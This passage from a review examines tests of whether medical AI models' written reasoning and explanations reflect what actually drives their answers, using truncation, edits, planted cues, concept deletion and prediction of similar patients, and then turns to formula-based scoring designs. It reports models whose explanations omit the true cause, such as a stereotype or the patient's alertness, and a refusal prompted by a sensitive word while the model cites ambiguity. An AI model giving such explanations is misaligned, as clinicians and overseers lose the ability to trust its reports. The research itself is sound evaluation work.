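If the answer depends on the reasoning, damaging the reasoning should sometimes change the answer. Lanham and colleagues tested this in several ways on a 175-billion-parameter model, using eight sets of multiple-choice questions. In one test, they cut the reasoning off early and asked for an answer. The reasoning changed the final answer less than 10% of the time on three sets of school science questions, but more than 60% of the time on algebra problems. In another, they inserted a mistake and let the model continue from there, and the question sets ranked similarly.

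They also tested two ways in which reasoning could help other than through its stated content. To see whether the extra text helps simply by giving the model more computation before it answers, they replaced the reasoning with rows of dots, which did not improve accuracy. They also paraphrased the reasoning to check whether its exact wording encoded information that people cannot read, and the paraphrases worked about as well as the original.

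After reasoning, a 13-billion-parameter model changed its answer more often than the 175-billion-parameter model did on seven of the eight sets. Lanham and colleagues suspect that a model relies on its reasoning mainly when it could not answer confidently without it. If this holds in medicine, a more capable model's written reasoning may have less influence on its answers to routine questions.

*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026) describes a medical version of the test for commercial models. This version replaces one reasoning step at a time with the word "redacted", reruns the question, and counts the step as causal if the answer changes. According to *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026), Afolabi and colleagues used this design on medical questions and found that only about 10% of steps were causal. Redacting a step improved the answer about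 as often as it made it worse. But redacting single steps can understate how much the reasoning matters, because two steps may each be enough to produce the answer.

Xu and colleagues made 17 kinds of changes to the models' reasoning, such as cutting it short, deleting a step or replacing a decisive word, and then let the models continue. The median change in accuracy was about zero. For nine of the eleven open models, 64% to 93% of questions had at least one shortened version of the reasoning that still led to the original answer. Xu and colleagues conclude that the visible reasoning is largely decorative. They also edited the questions themselves. In 72.9% of the clinically meaningful edits, the models neither mentioned the change nor altered their answer.

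The researchers acknowledge that a model with damaged reasoning still has the original question and can solve it again. Their result therefore shows that these models seldom need the text to reach their answer, but not that the text has no influence. The open models were also fairly small, with 7 to 14 billion parameters, and the researchers could not see the reasoning of the three commercial models.

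### Changing one clinical detail

CoT-Mediate, a test that Bhowal and Mahanta (2026), in *Position, Not Provenance*, developed for medical vision-language models, asks for more than a changed answer. It works as follows:

1. The model looks at an image and writes its reasoning and an answer. For instance, LLaVA-Med wrote that "the cardiac silhouette appears to be enlarged in the image", meaning the outline of the heart.
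2. Another language model, GPT-4o mini, changes exactly one clinical detail. It might replace "enlarged" with "normal in size".
3. GPT-4o mini also states which answer follows from the edited text. If the question was whether the heart is enlarged, the implied answer is now "no".
4. The tested model gets the image, the question and the edited text, and answers again.

The score is the share of cases in which the model switches to the answer that the edited reasoning implies. It covers only edits that imply a different answer from the one the model gives with its original reasoning.

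Bhowal and Mahanta supplied the edited text in two ways. In the first, they put it in the prompt under the label "Evidence" and told the model to rely on it alone. In the second, they put it where the model's own reasoning would be, so the model only had to write the answer. The images and questions came from VQA-RAD, which contains 3,515 questions that clinicians wrote about roughly 315 radiology images. The table gives results with 95% confidence intervals for the closed questions, nearly all of which are yes-or-no.

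| Model | Edit shown as outside evidence | Edit placed in the model's own reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Med (7 billion parameters) | 33.3% (28.9–37.6) | 73.5% (69.5–77.5) |
| MedGemma (4 billion parameters) | 55.9% (50.8–60.8) | 61.6% (56.7–66.3) |

LLaVA-Med seems to either mostly ignore its reasoning or mostly follow it, depending on how the researchers supply the text. Paraphrases with no clinical change altered at most 3.3% of answers, so rewording does not explain the effect. Bhowal and Mahanta consider the second method the stronger test because it checks whether the model uses a statement already in its reasoning, not whether it accepts someone else's claim. This method requires access that commercial services may not give, so hospitals that buy those services may be unable to repeat the test.

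Telling the model that the text is its own does not have the same effect as putting the text in its reasoning. When the prompt introduced the edited text to LLaVA-Med as "your own earlier finding", without the instruction to rely on it, the model gave the implied answer in only 16.0% of cases. The rate was 24.2% when the prompt attributed the text to a senior radiologist and 24.0% when it named a medical student. MedGemma's rates were 45.9%, 46.1% and 42.5%, respectively.

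These figures suggest that a radiologist who corrects a language model's written reasoning can't count on the answer changing to match. The edits in CoT-Mediate were often false, however, and true corrections that agree with the image might work better. In a concept bottleneck, changing the spiculation score always changes the total by a known amount.

### Left and right

The score also depends on which detail changes. The table shows the three types of edit with at least 25 cases for both models. Each cell gives the score for outside evidence, then the score for text in the model's own reasoning.

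| Changed detail | LLaVA-Med | MedGemma |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a finding is present | 42.4%, 86.0% | 71.9%, 74.3% |
| Size | 17.5%, 72.5% | 44.8%, 63.5% |
| Left or right | 3.4%, 17.2% | 26.3%, 47.4% |

Both models responded least when the side named in the reasoning was changed, although this finding is based on only 29 cases for LLaVA-Med and 38 for MedGemma. Confusing left and right can lead a surgeon to operate on the wrong side, so a radiologist should be especially careful not to treat the side named in the reasoning as the basis for the answer. Bhowal and Mahanta suggest that the cause may be how the models represent sides internally, but they did not test this. The models might also have taken the side directly from the image, which would be good for the patient but would still mean that the written reasoning did not determine the answer.

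### Taking the image away

To test how much the image keeps a model from changing its answer, Bhowal and Mahanta replaced it with a plain grey one and again presented the edited text as outside evidence. The share of answers that changed rose from 36.3% to 38.7% for LLaVA-Med and from 55.9% to 68.3% for MedGemma. The original image had evidently kept MedGemma from following some of the false text, but had little such effect on LLaVA-Med.

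The answers that did not change are more troubling. When given a blank image, text that implied the opposite answer and an instruction to rely only on that text, LLaVA-Med still gave its original answer in 61.3% of cases and MedGemma in 31.7%. Neither the image nor the text supported those answers, so they presumably came from the wording of the question and from patterns in the training data, such as which answer usually follows that kind of question. Wu and colleagues similarly found that models that answered directly stayed fairly accurate when the image was removed. The question, which is part of the case *x*, is therefore another direct route to the answer, and a radiologist who reads only about findings in the image would not know that the model had used it.

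### Why the tests seem to disagree

Xu and colleagues found that damaging a model's reasoning hardly affects its accuracy, while Bhowal and Mahanta found that editing the reasoning usually changes the answer when the edited version appears in the model's own text. The two teams tested different models, but both results could be true of the same model. Suppose, for illustration, that the scan adds 2 to the log-odds of "yes" and the reasoning adds 3.

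| Reasoning | From the scan | From the text | Total | Probability of "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | +2 | +3 | +5 | 99% |
| Deleted | +2 | 0 | +2 | 88% |
| Reversed | +2 | −3 | −1 | 27% |

The answer stays "yes" when the reasoning is deleted but changes to "no" when the reasoning is reversed. A deletion test would therefore classify the reasoning as decorative, while CoT-Mediate would classify it as driving the answer. The reasoning can override the scan, but the model does not need it to reach the original answer. Xu and colleagues also let their models continue reasoning after an edit, which gave the models a chance to recover, while Bhowal and Mahanta made theirs answer at once.

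*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* describes another kind of test, which removes the knowledge behind a reasoning step from the model's parameters. Deleting only the written step would leave that knowledge in place. The thesis also reports that training a model to do better on one test of its reasoning does not reliably improve its results on others. Developers who claim that a model's reasoning is faithful should therefore say which test they used.

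### Reasoning that steers the answer and leaves out the cause

CoT-Mediate shows that the text can steer the answer. But a model could score 100% and still leave the cause out of its text, as SELOR can when scanner grain decides which rule it shows. The grain of a scanner used mostly for heart patients might lead a model to write "the heart is enlarged" and then answer "yes" because of that sentence. Changing the sentence would change the answer every time, but the text would never mention the grain. In the invented example above, the grain could also account for the 2 points that come directly from the scan, which the test would not reveal either.

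The score doesn't establish that the reasoning matches the image. Bhowal and Mahanta built a step that checks the original reasoning against the image, but left it out of this experiment because it relies on a second model that would need its own validation. No clinician checked GPT-4o mini's edits or implied answers. Bhowal and Mahanta argue that GPT-4o mini's errors largely cancel when they compare the two ways of supplying the text, but those errors could still affect each individual rate.

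A model that follows its written reasoning also follows the mistakes in it. Of the 374 yes-or-no questions that MedGemma answered correctly with its original reasoning shown as evidence, it got 172 wrong after that reasoning was edited. The edits corrected 46 of its wrong answers, and overall accuracy fell from 71.8% to 47.6%. Wu and colleagues say the same dependence explains why models lose accuracy when they reason from their own incorrect description of a scan.

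A model may write "enlarged" because of the heart or because of the image's grain. Telling which would require changing the image or looking inside the network while it writes. The October 2026 review *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* found no clinical study that intervenes on a model's internal representations or compares them with its written reasoning.

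## Whether the reasons a model cites are the ones that move its answer

Editing a model's written reasoning tests whether the answer follows the text, but not whether the text names the facts about the patient that produced the answer. To test that, researchers change the case and check whether the answer responds as the explanation would lead a reader to expect. They add a misleading cue, delete the findings an explanation cites, estimate how strongly each fact affects the answer, or ask an observer to predict the model's answer for a similar patient. These methods need only inputs and outputs, so a hospital could try them on a commercial model whose internals it cannot see.

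### Planted cues

A planted cue pushes the model towards one answer without being a good reason for it. If the answer changes with the cue but the explanation does not mention the cue, the explanation has left out a cause of the answer.

Turpin and colleagues made this test well known in 2023 with *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. Some of their questions asked a model to choose between two people on deliberately thin evidence, such as what each was doing or saying. Some of the models' explanations used that evidence to justify a choice that came from a social stereotype. In an example inspired by that work, *Walk the Talk?* (Matton, Ness and colleagues, 2025) asked GPT-3.5 whether a 54-year-old man or a 26-year-old woman was better qualified for a nursing job. The question was asked 100 times, and the model chose the woman 74% of the time. When only the genders were swapped,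 it chose the 54-year-old, now the woman, 70% of the time. Its explanations cited age, traits and skills, but never gender.

*Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (Chen and colleagues, 2025) applied the test to models that write a long chain of thought before answering, and found that the chain does not always reveal what led to the answer. Moll and colleagues applied the method to chest X-rays. According to Bhowal, Mahanta and colleagues, Moll's team added a fake radiologist's opinion, a leaked answer or a box drawn on the image, then checked whether the model's reasoning mentioned it. Cues in the text changed the explanations more than cues in the image did, and accuracy was a poor guide to the quality of an explanation.

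Not every cue misleads models. *Faithful or Just Plausible?* tested whether the position of the answer among the options would bias commercial models on medical exam questions. Accuracy hardly changed, and even rose slightly when the cue favoured a wrong option. The researchers suggest that newer models may resist this cue, or that the questions were easy enough for it not to matter. But a planted hint at a wrong answer lowered accuracy substantially.

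A model's resistance to cues is good for patients but makes the test less informative, because the test can only use cases in which a cue changed the answer. Suppose a hint changes 30 answers out of 100, and six of those 30 explanations mention it, giving a disclosure rate of 20%. If the hint changes only two of a later model's answers, that model's rate rests on two explanations. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* calls this a vanishing signal. It quotes the documentation for Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which Anthropic concedes that it had no viable dedicated evaluation of whether the model's reasoning was faithful. The exam result suggests that the signal has not yet disappeared in medicine.

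A model that disclosed every hint could still misreport which symptom determined its answer in a case without hints. To test for that, researchers have to change the clinical facts in the case.

### Deleting the findings an explanation cites

Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, gave six language models 150 questions from MedQA, a collection of questions in the style of the American medical licensing exam. Each model chose an answer and named the clinical concepts behind it. The researchers then deleted one cited concept at a time from the question and asked again. They counted a concept as causal if the answer changed:

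score = cited concepts whose deletion changes the answer / all cited concepts

They report that only 23.3% of cited concepts passed, or fewer than 1.2 out of five, though the scores they list for the individual models average 25%. One of their examples shows how the count works and how fragile it is.

In one question, a newborn girl has a small lower jaw, a cleft palate and a single great vessel leaving her heart. Her mother had taken lithium and had an alcohol use disorder. Asked what an evaluation would most likely find, GPT-4o mini chose low parathyroid hormone, which it linked to DiGeorge syndrome, a condition caused by a missing piece of chromosome 22.

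| Cited concept | Answer after deletion | Counted as causal |
|---|---|---|
| Abnormal physical features | Unchanged | No |
| Heart defect | Changed to a sign of bowel obstruction | Yes |
| Mother's substance use | Unchanged | No |
| DiGeorge syndrome | Changed | Yes |
| Underactive parathyroid glands | Changed | Yes |

The explanation therefore scores 3/5, or 0.60. The test clearly worked for the heart defect, because deleting it from the case changed the answer. The last two rows are harder to interpret because neither the syndrome nor the parathyroid problem appears in the case as printed. Both are the model's conclusions, and the parathyroid problem nearly restates the answer the model chose. If the researchers deleted that problem from the answer options, the model had to pick something else. If there was nothing to delete, the new answer presumably came from chance.

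Language models often answer the same question differently on different runs, so some changes in answer may be due to chance. In a separate test, Bolla and colleagues had GPT-4o mini reword each question three times while keeping the clinical details. One rewording of the newborn's case changed the answer, although the printed part of it mentions only "distinct facial features" and may have lost some detail. The table compares the effects of deletion and rewording across all the questions. Its last column is calculated from the share of answers that stayed the same.

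| Model | Accuracy | Deletions that changed the answer | Rewordings that changed the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 79% | 25% | 16% |
| GLM-4.7 | 72% | 28% | 30% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 82% | 33% | 14% |
| MiniMax | 83% | 13% | 14% |
| MedGemma | 87% | 23% | 10% |
| OpenBioLLM | 55% | 28% | 51% |

For three of the six models, rewording the question changed the answer at least as often as deleting a reason the model had given for it. The comparison is rough because rewording alters the whole question and deletion only part of it, but it means that some of the concepts counted as causal probably were not. Answers can also change when the same question is repeated. If a model gives its usual answer nine times out of ten, two runs will disagree about 18% of the time. Bolla and colleagues did not subtract any such baseline from their scores.

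### Why correct answers score lower

Explanations of correct answers scored lower than explanations of incorrect ones, 0.212 (95% confidence interval 0.194 to 0.230) against 0.398 (0.358 to 0.439). All six models showed this pattern. Bolla and colleagues suspect that a model often reaches the right answer by a shortcut and then gives plausible clinical reasons for it.

That may be so, but two other explanations would produce the same gap. One is that a model is probably less stable on questions it gets wrong, so its answer changes more often whatever is deleted. Answers that varied more between runs did have higher scores (a rank correlation of −0.466 between consistency and score). For MedGemma's least consistent answers the score was 0.900, which would mean that nine in ten cited concepts were individually indispensable. It seems more likely that the answers would have changed anyway.

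The other explanation is redundancy. Deletion tests only whether a finding is necessary. If either of two findings is enough for the diagnosis, deleting one at a time never changes the answer, and the explanation scores 0 out of 2 although the model used both. Exam questions often contain several clues to the right answer, whereas a wrong answer may depend on one misread clue. MiniMax's scores of 0.035 on the easy questions and 0.382 on the 23 hard ones also fit this explanation. Bolla and colleagues acknowledge that deletion can leave redundant clues intact, and they propose deleting several concepts at once. The gap is weak evidence of shortcuts until someone does that and repeats each question enough times to measure how often the answer changes by chance.

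In a test that did not depend on deletion, Bolla and colleagues asked a model the same question ten times and compared the concepts it cited. The average overlap between two runs, measured as shared concepts divided by all concepts on either list, was between 3% and 14% depending on the model. Some of this variation may be different wording for the same idea, but the reasons a clinician reads still depend a good deal on which run she sees. They also found that different models agreed on 81% of answers but shared only 8.8% of cited concepts, which they treat as a warning against relying on consensus. But repeated runs of a single model overlap about as little.

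### Estimating how much each fact matters

A deletion that moves a model from 90% to 60% confidence in an answer will usually leave the answer unchanged, and the test will record no effect. Matton and colleagues measure the change in the whole distribution of answers instead. They ask the model each question 50 times, alter one concept, and ask another 50 times. If *P*(*y*) is the share of responses that give answer *y* to the original question and *P*′(*y*) the share after the change, the effect of the concept is

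Σ *P*′(*y*) log[*P*′(*y*) / *P*(*y*)]

averaged over the different ways of altering it. This quantity is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, and it is 0 when the two distributions are the same. If 90% of responses chose A and 10% chose B, and deleting a symptom changes the split to 60% and 40%, the effect is 0.6 × log(0.6/0.9) + 0.4 × log(0.4/0.1) = 0.31, using natural logarithms. The most common answer is still A.

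They also record how often the model's explanations present each concept as an influence. For each question, they measure faithfulness as the correlation, across concepts, between a concept's effect and how often the explanations mention it. A score of 1 means the model mentions concepts in proportion to their effects, 0 means mentions and effects are unrelated, and a negative score means the model tends to mention the concepts that matter less.

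GPT-4o identified the concepts and wrote the altered questions. Because 50 responses still give a noisy estimate, a statistical model pooled the results, on the assumption that similar concepts, such as clinical tests, have effects of similar size across the dataset. The altered medical questions only removed concepts and did not change their values. It is hard to say, for instance, whether raising a measure of heart function from 30 to 35 should matter.

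On 30 MedQA questions about described patients, the scores were moderate to low:

| Model | Faithfulness | 90% credible interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.50 | 0.18 to 0.77 |
| GPT-4o | 0.34 | 0.05 to 0.65 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.30 | 0.01 to 0.59 |

The intervals overlap so much that the ranking means little, and all three models date from 2024 or earlier. The individual questions are more informative. In one, a 19-year-old woman collapses at cheerleading practice with low blood pressure and a slow pulse. At the hospital she is alert and oriented, insists that she is fat, and refuses fluids and meals. The model must choose the best long-term treatment from options that include cognitive behavioural therapy and in-patient psychiatric care. The table shows three of the concepts for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

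| Concept | Effect on the answer | Explanations that cite it |
|---|---|---|
| Mental state on arrival | 0.32 | 0% |
| Vital signs on arrival | 0.07 | 100% |
| Refusal of treatment | 0.10 | 96% |

The patient's alertness has the largest effect of any fact in the question, but it never appears in the explanations. A doctor who read them would think the decision rested on her blood pressure and her refusal of treatment, and would have no reason to check whether she was alert. The question's overall score is −0.27, with an interval from −0.75 to 0.22. The correlation for these three concepts alone would be close to −1, so the other concepts and the pooling raise it considerably.

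GPT-4o's score of 0.13 on the same question shows a weakness of using a correlation. The three concepts had effects of only 0.04, 0.04 and 0.02 on its answers, so it hardly matters whether its explanations cite them in the right order. Yet a correlation weighs the order as heavily as it would if the effects were large.

Unlike a planted cue, this method can find influences that nobody suspected. One of the social-bias questions from Turpin and colleagues asked which of two men, one rich and one low-income, was incompetent. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o nearly always declined to choose, citing the question's ambiguity. When Matton and colleagues removed the men's incomes, both models frequently picked one of them. The question was still just as ambiguous, so the mention of income had evidently triggered the refusal. The researchers think safety training is the likely cause. A medical model could similarly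 withhold an opinion because of a sensitive word in the record and cite the clinical evidence as the reason.

Like deletion, altering one concept at a time can miss the influence of redundant findings, and Matton and colleagues say their method sometimes fails when concepts are correlated. Changing values can also create impossible patients. When *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* changed values in breast cancer records, one result was a woman in her thirties who had gone through menopause at 40 or later. A model's response to such a patient may not reveal much about how it treats real ones.

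### Predicting the model's answer for a similar patient

That paper, by Mayne, Kang and colleagues, instead takes its similar patients from real records. Its test is based on what a clinician might want from an explanation. Reading the explanation for the model's diagnosis of heart disease in one patient should help her predict the model's diagnosis for the next.

An observer, which in the experiments is another language model, sees one patient, the model's answer, and a second patient who differs in one or two recorded features. It predicts the model's answer for the second patient, once without the explanation of the first answer and once with it. The measure is

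normalized simulatability gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If the observer is right 70% of the time without the explanation and 79% with it, the gain is 0.09/0.30 = 0.30, which means the explanation removed 30% of the observer's errors. A gain of 1 means perfect prediction, and a negative gain means the explanations made the observer's predictions worse.

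Mayne, Kang and colleagues tested 18 models from five families, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 7,000 pairs of cases from seven datasets. Five other models or members of the same families acted as observers. The average gain ranged from 11% to 37% across the 18 models. Because a model that contradicts itself cannot be fully predictable, they also estimated the highest possible gain for two of the models. It was 78% for Qwen3-32B, whose explanations achieved 36%, and 91% for Gemma 3 27B, whose explanations achieved 35%. Random variation therefore accounts for only part of why the explanations fell short of a 100% gain.

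Between 5% and 15% of explanations were highly misleading, meaning that all five observers predicted wrongly after reading them. The rate was highest for small models, at 15.1% for the smallest Qwen model, but it was still 6.4% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 7.7% for GPT-5.2.

### What the health data add

Three of the seven datasets are medical, covering heart disease, diabetes in women of Pima heritage, and breast cancer recurrence. Explanations helped most on the diabetes dataset, with an average gain of 42.8%, and least on moral dilemmas about self-driving cars, with an average gain of 6.0%.

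On breast cancer, explanations were 1.83 times as likely to be highly misleading to the observers when the two patients differed in whether they had received radiotherapy as when they did not. The tumour's degree of malignancy had the largest influence on the models' answers, but differences in it did not make highly misleading explanations more likely. So the models conveyed the role of malignancy reasonably well and the role of radiotherapy badly. An average gain would not show this difference, which an oncologist would need to know about.

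She would also need to know that the answers were often poor. No model was right about heart disease more than 61% of the time, or about diabetes more than 67.4%. In the breast cancer study, predicting "no recurrence" for everyone would have been right about 70% of the time. Most of the models did worse than that, and one was right only 27.8% of the time. An explanation can help her foresee a model's mistakes, but it doesn't correct them. The model's stated confidence is not much help in judging whether an answer is correct. Across all the datasets, explanations given with high confidence improved predictions of the model's answers more than those given with low confidence, yet the high-confidence answers were correct less often (57% against 68%).

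The records are also much simpler than real ones. Each patient has 8 to 13 features, sorted into broad categories, and the question has two possible answers. For Qwen3-32B, the gain fell steadily as the second patient differed from the first in more features, and a clinician's next patient will usually differ in more than two.

### How much of the gain needs a true account

An explanation might help an observer simply by supplying sensible medical reasoning. To test this, Mayne, Kang and colleagues replaced each model's explanation with one from another family's model that had given the same answer. The table shows the gain for the top three models in each family.

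| Family | With its own explanation | With another family's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

A model's own explanation was better in every family, by more than chance would explain. The researchers take this as evidence that models have some privileged knowledge of how they decide. The result does support that, but it could also arise because two models differ in their general medical beliefs, which a model's explanation would express even if the model could not observe its own computation.

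The size of the difference seems more important for a clinician. Explanations written by another model, with no access to the original model's workings, gave 88% to 95% of the gain, so most of the benefit comes from information that any competent model could supply. Explanations help partly by correcting the observers' habit of expecting the answer to change. When it stayed the same for the second patient, observers wrongly predicted a change in 17% to 39% of cases without an explanation, and in 12% to 20% with one. The two strongest observers gained only about 5 percentage points in accuracy from explanations, compared with 11 or 12 for the others. A doctor who already predicts the model well might gain even less, but the study did not test doctors.

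### Why the tests seem to disagree

Bolla and colleagues conclude that most cited reasons are not the ones that drive the answer. Mayne, Kang and colleagues argue in favor of much the same kind of explanation. Differences in the models and questions explain some of this disagreement, but the tests would also give conflicting results for a single model, because they score different things. Two invented nodule models illustrate this.

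One model calls a nodule suspicious if it is spiculated or growing. When a nodule is both, the model explains that either finding alone would have been enough. The other model uses only size but cites spiculation as its reason. It is used in the hospital described earlier, where the large nodules are always the spiculated ones.

| Test | Uses either finding, and says so | Uses size, but cites spikes |
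|---|---|---|
| Delete each cited finding | Answer never changes: fails | Answer doesn't change: fails |
| Predict similar real patients | Predictions correct: passes | Predictions correct: passes |
| True account of the decision? | Yes | No |

Both models fail the deletion test and pass the prediction test, so deletion rejects a true explanation and prediction accepts a false one. An observer who believes that the second model relies on spikes will predict every answer correctly, because no patient in this hospital has a large, smooth nodule. Taking similar patients from real records avoids impossible cases but preserves the correlations that allow a false reason to pass. Testing the second model on an artificial nodule that was large and smooth would immediately show that its stated reason is false.

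A planted cue would not distinguish the two models either. Both might ignore a colleague's hint, or follow it and report doing so, without revealing anything about spikes. Matton and colleagues' measure, which alters one concept at a time, would detect no effect of either finding in the first model.

The tests are more useful together than alone. Deleting both findings at once would change the first model's answer, while deleting spikes but keeping size would not change the second's. A high predictive gain is therefore not enough for a developer to rule out the second model, and a critic needs more than a low deletion score to rule out the first.

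### Whether existing tests suit language models at all

*From Plausible to Actionable*, a July 2026 position paper, rejects existing tests of faithfulness for language models' own explanations. It first argues that language models violate three assumptions that Jacovi and Goldberg had identified behind such tests.

The tests assume that two models give the same predictions only if they reason in the same way. But the same language model can give different answers and explanations on different runs, and equally accurate models can explain their decisions very differently. The tests also assume that a model treats similar inputs similarly unless its reasoning differs, but removing a comma can change a language model's answer. Finally, they assume that some parts of the input matter more than others and that the parts contribute independently. A language model may ignore the input and answer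 from what it learned in training. It may keep reporting a positive sentiment after every word expressing it has been removed. It may also refuse to answer a question that editing has made unnatural, or react to traces left by another model that edited it.

The first two objections are serious for a study that asks each question only once, and they are also a real concern for the deletion scores above. But both are about noise, which researchers can measure. Matton and colleagues used 50 responses per question, and Bhowal, Mahanta and colleagues checked how often a harmless paraphrase changed the answer before they interpreted an edit. Mayne, Kang and colleagues estimated how predictable a perfectly explained model could be. Studies should plan for the extra queries these precautions require rather than abandon the tests.

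The objection about knowledge from training partly supports the tests, as the position paper concedes. If a model attributes its diagnosis to a heart defect and gives the same diagnosis with the defect deleted, the explanation may well be unfaithful, which is what the test is meant to detect. Without further deletions, though, the test cannot distinguish this from a case where other findings were enough for the diagnosis. The objection about artificial edits carries less weight against tests that use real patients. *From Plausible to Actionable* sets prediction tests aside in a footnote because it considers them rooted in faithfulness and plausibility, so it does not answer the best evidence against its position. It also reports no experiment of its own.

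It also claims that a language model has no access to the process that produces its answers, so its explanations are unlikely to be real introspection. The advantage of a model's own explanations over an outsider's is some evidence against this, but at 2 to 4 percentage points it is too small to settle the matter.

Even a sound test that averages over many questions cannot guarantee that the explanation a clinician is reading is faithful. Mayne, Kang and colleagues say their measure describes the average case and, like earlier ones, may not give enough assurance where safety depends on the worst case.

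The position paper favors judging explanations by whether they help people make better decisions, but it acknowledges that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful one. For medicine, it suggests that a language model could present the evidence for and against each candidate diagnosis and leave the decision to the doctor, who could check each argument against the patient without asking how the model had reached a conclusion. But the model would still select the evidence, and if it left out that the patient was alert on arrival, the doctor would have to notice that herself.

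## Tying a language model's explanation to the decision

Tests can detect an unfaithful explanation but not prevent one. Some designs try to prevent it by letting the language model influence the decision only through the text it writes. Others leave the decision process unchanged and either train the model's explanations to match its behaviour or check that they do.

### From a note to a score

The simplest design takes the decision away from the language model. The model reads a patient's note and fills in a form, and a fixed formula computes a score from the form. Take this invented note from an emergency department:

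> A 52-year-old woman has had a chest ache for two hours, and it gets worse when her ribs are pressed. She has type 2 diabetes and high blood pressure, and takes metformin, amlodipine and atorvastatin. She has never smoked, has a BMI of 24 and has no family history of heart disease. Her ECG is normal, and her troponin is 1.5 times the upper limit.

The HEART score estimates the risk of a serious heart problem in patients with chest pain. It gives 0 to 2 points for each of five items. One or two risk factors, such as diabetes, add 1 point, and three or more add 2. A total of 0 to 3 means low risk, 4 to 6 moderate and 7 or more high. The note does not mention high cholesterol, but the drug atorvastatin lowers it.

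| Item | Finding | Points | Points if the model misses the cholesterol |
|---|---|---|---|
| History | Slightly suspicious | 0 | 0 |
| ECG | Normal | 0 | 0 |
| Age | 52 | 1 | 1 |
| Risk factors | Diabetes, blood pressure, cholesterol | 2 | 1 |
| Troponin | 1.5 times the limit | 1 | 1 |
| Total | | 4 (moderate) | 3 (low) |

The formula adds correctly in both columns, and both printouts are faithful because each score depends on exactly the findings listed. The error occurred when the list was made from the note. A doctor who notices that the list contains only two risk factors can add the third and get the right score.

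In *Tool-Augmented Large Language Models for Reliable Medical Calculation from Patient Notes*, Zhong, Luo and colleagues (2026) describe a real case of this error, in which a missed statin lowered a man's score from 5 to 4. In their system, GPT-5.5 writes a short program for each of 55 medical calculators, and a much smaller model extracts the inputs from each note. On 1,100 test notes, the system gave the right answer 86.73% of the time, compared with 69.46% for the same small model trained to answer directly. The gain over a stronger model is less clear, since Claude Sonnet 4.6 reached 86.24% in another group's test by writing and running code as it worked through each case.

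The small model extracted 97.47% of the inputs correctly, but a calculator needs six on average, and one wrong input can make the answer wrong. Extraction errors accounted for 80 of the 146 wrong answers, and errors in the programs accounted for the other 66. One program searched for "cortisone" before "hydrocortisone", matched it inside the longer word, and converted the dose for the wrong steroid. GPT-5.5 had checked each program on only eight examples. Calculators written by people also contain errors. *MedCalc-Bench Doesn't Measure What You Think* (2026) found more than 20 in the calculators behind the benchmark, including mistakes in HEART and in the pneumonia score CURB-65. (Zhong and colleagues used a corrected version of the benchmark.) The guarantee that the score follows from the listed findings therefore protects patients only if someone has also checked the formula.

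### Findings the note does not mention

It is debatable whether missing the cholesterol in the invented note is an error. Doctors often prescribe statins to people with diabetes whatever their cholesterol, so the drug is at most a hint that it is high. In *Unknown is not normal*, Vera Zúñiga (2026) has the language model mark each finding as present, absent or unknown. A program then works out which totals are still possible. For this note they are 3 and 4, which fall into different risk categories, so the program prompts the doctor for the cholesterol finding. It does this only when an unknown finding could change the category.

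Many systems instead treat anything missing from the note as normal. On 1,200 synthetic cases, that convention put 8.5% of patients in too low a risk category, compared with 0.1% when the program requested the missing information. Vera Zúñiga designed half of the notes to contain too little information to determine the category, so the rate in an ordinary clinic could differ. But real notes are often incomplete too. Of 584 published case reports, only 52% contained enough information to determine the category, and for HEART only 13% did.

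His program also rejects any finding unless the model supplies a quotation for it that appears word for word in the note. This guarantees that the quotation exists, but not that it supports the finding.

### Results on hospital records

Hospital records are less tidy than case reports. In *Development of an LLM pipeline exceeding physician-documented cardiovascular risk scores*, Roeschl, Hoffmann and colleagues (2026) tested six language models on the original German records of 255 heart patients in Berlin. The models computed two simple points scores, HAS-BLED for bleeding and CHA₂DS₂-VASc for stroke, and EuroSCORE II, a logistic formula for the risk of dying after heart surgery. The table gives averages over the six models. Agreement is measured against the risk categories that cardiologists assigned on review, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

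| Method | HAS-BLED items correct | CHA₂DS₂-VASc items correct | EuroSCORE II items correct | Agreement on risk category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model answers directly | 93.0% | 91.7% | 91.9% | 0.32 |
| Model extracts, formula computes | 99.3% | 97.4% | 95.0% | 0.78 |
| Same, with retrieved literature in place of expert instructions | – | – | – | 0.39 |
| Scores the treating doctors had recorded | – | – | – | 0.31 |

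When the models answered directly, they also listed the items behind each score. For EuroSCORE II, five of the six models gave a score that matched their own list in at most 15.8% of cases, even though most of the listed items were correct. Calculating the score from the listed items with a fixed formula rules out this kind of unfaithfulness.

A fixed formula cannot explain the whole improvement, because the version with retrieved literature also used one and reached only 0.39. The rest of the gain seems to come from the experts' instructions, which defined each item and listed indirect signs of it. In HAS-BLED, for example, "hypertension" means a systolic pressure above 160, but models answering directly often gave the point to patients whose blood pressure was well controlled. A hospital that adopts this design will need experts to write such definitions, and Roeschl and colleagues warn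 that theirs may partly fit one institution's habits. Their reviewers also assumed normal values for missing laboratory results, the convention that Vera Zúñiga criticises.

Ferreira Santos, de Brito Duarte and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models approach clinician performance in ESC cardiovascular risk stratification*, found a similar pattern on 30 invented patients. Eleven models extracted the standard risk factors almost perfectly, but the best model's agreement with the experts' risk categories was only 0.69. In the 20 patients to whom the European SCORE2 formula applied, computing it from the models' extracted values raised agreement to between 0.85 and 0.90. When the models answered directly, they were at a disadvantage because they had to recall the formula.

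### Answering from the explanation alone

Most clinical questions have no formula. In a more general design, one language model reads the case and writes an explanation, and a second model answers from that explanation without access to the case. In the notation used earlier, the answer comes from *p*(*y* | *r*) instead of *p*(*y* | *x*, *r*). For example, the second model might receive only "solid nodule, 14 mm, spiculated margin" and be asked whether to recommend a biopsy.

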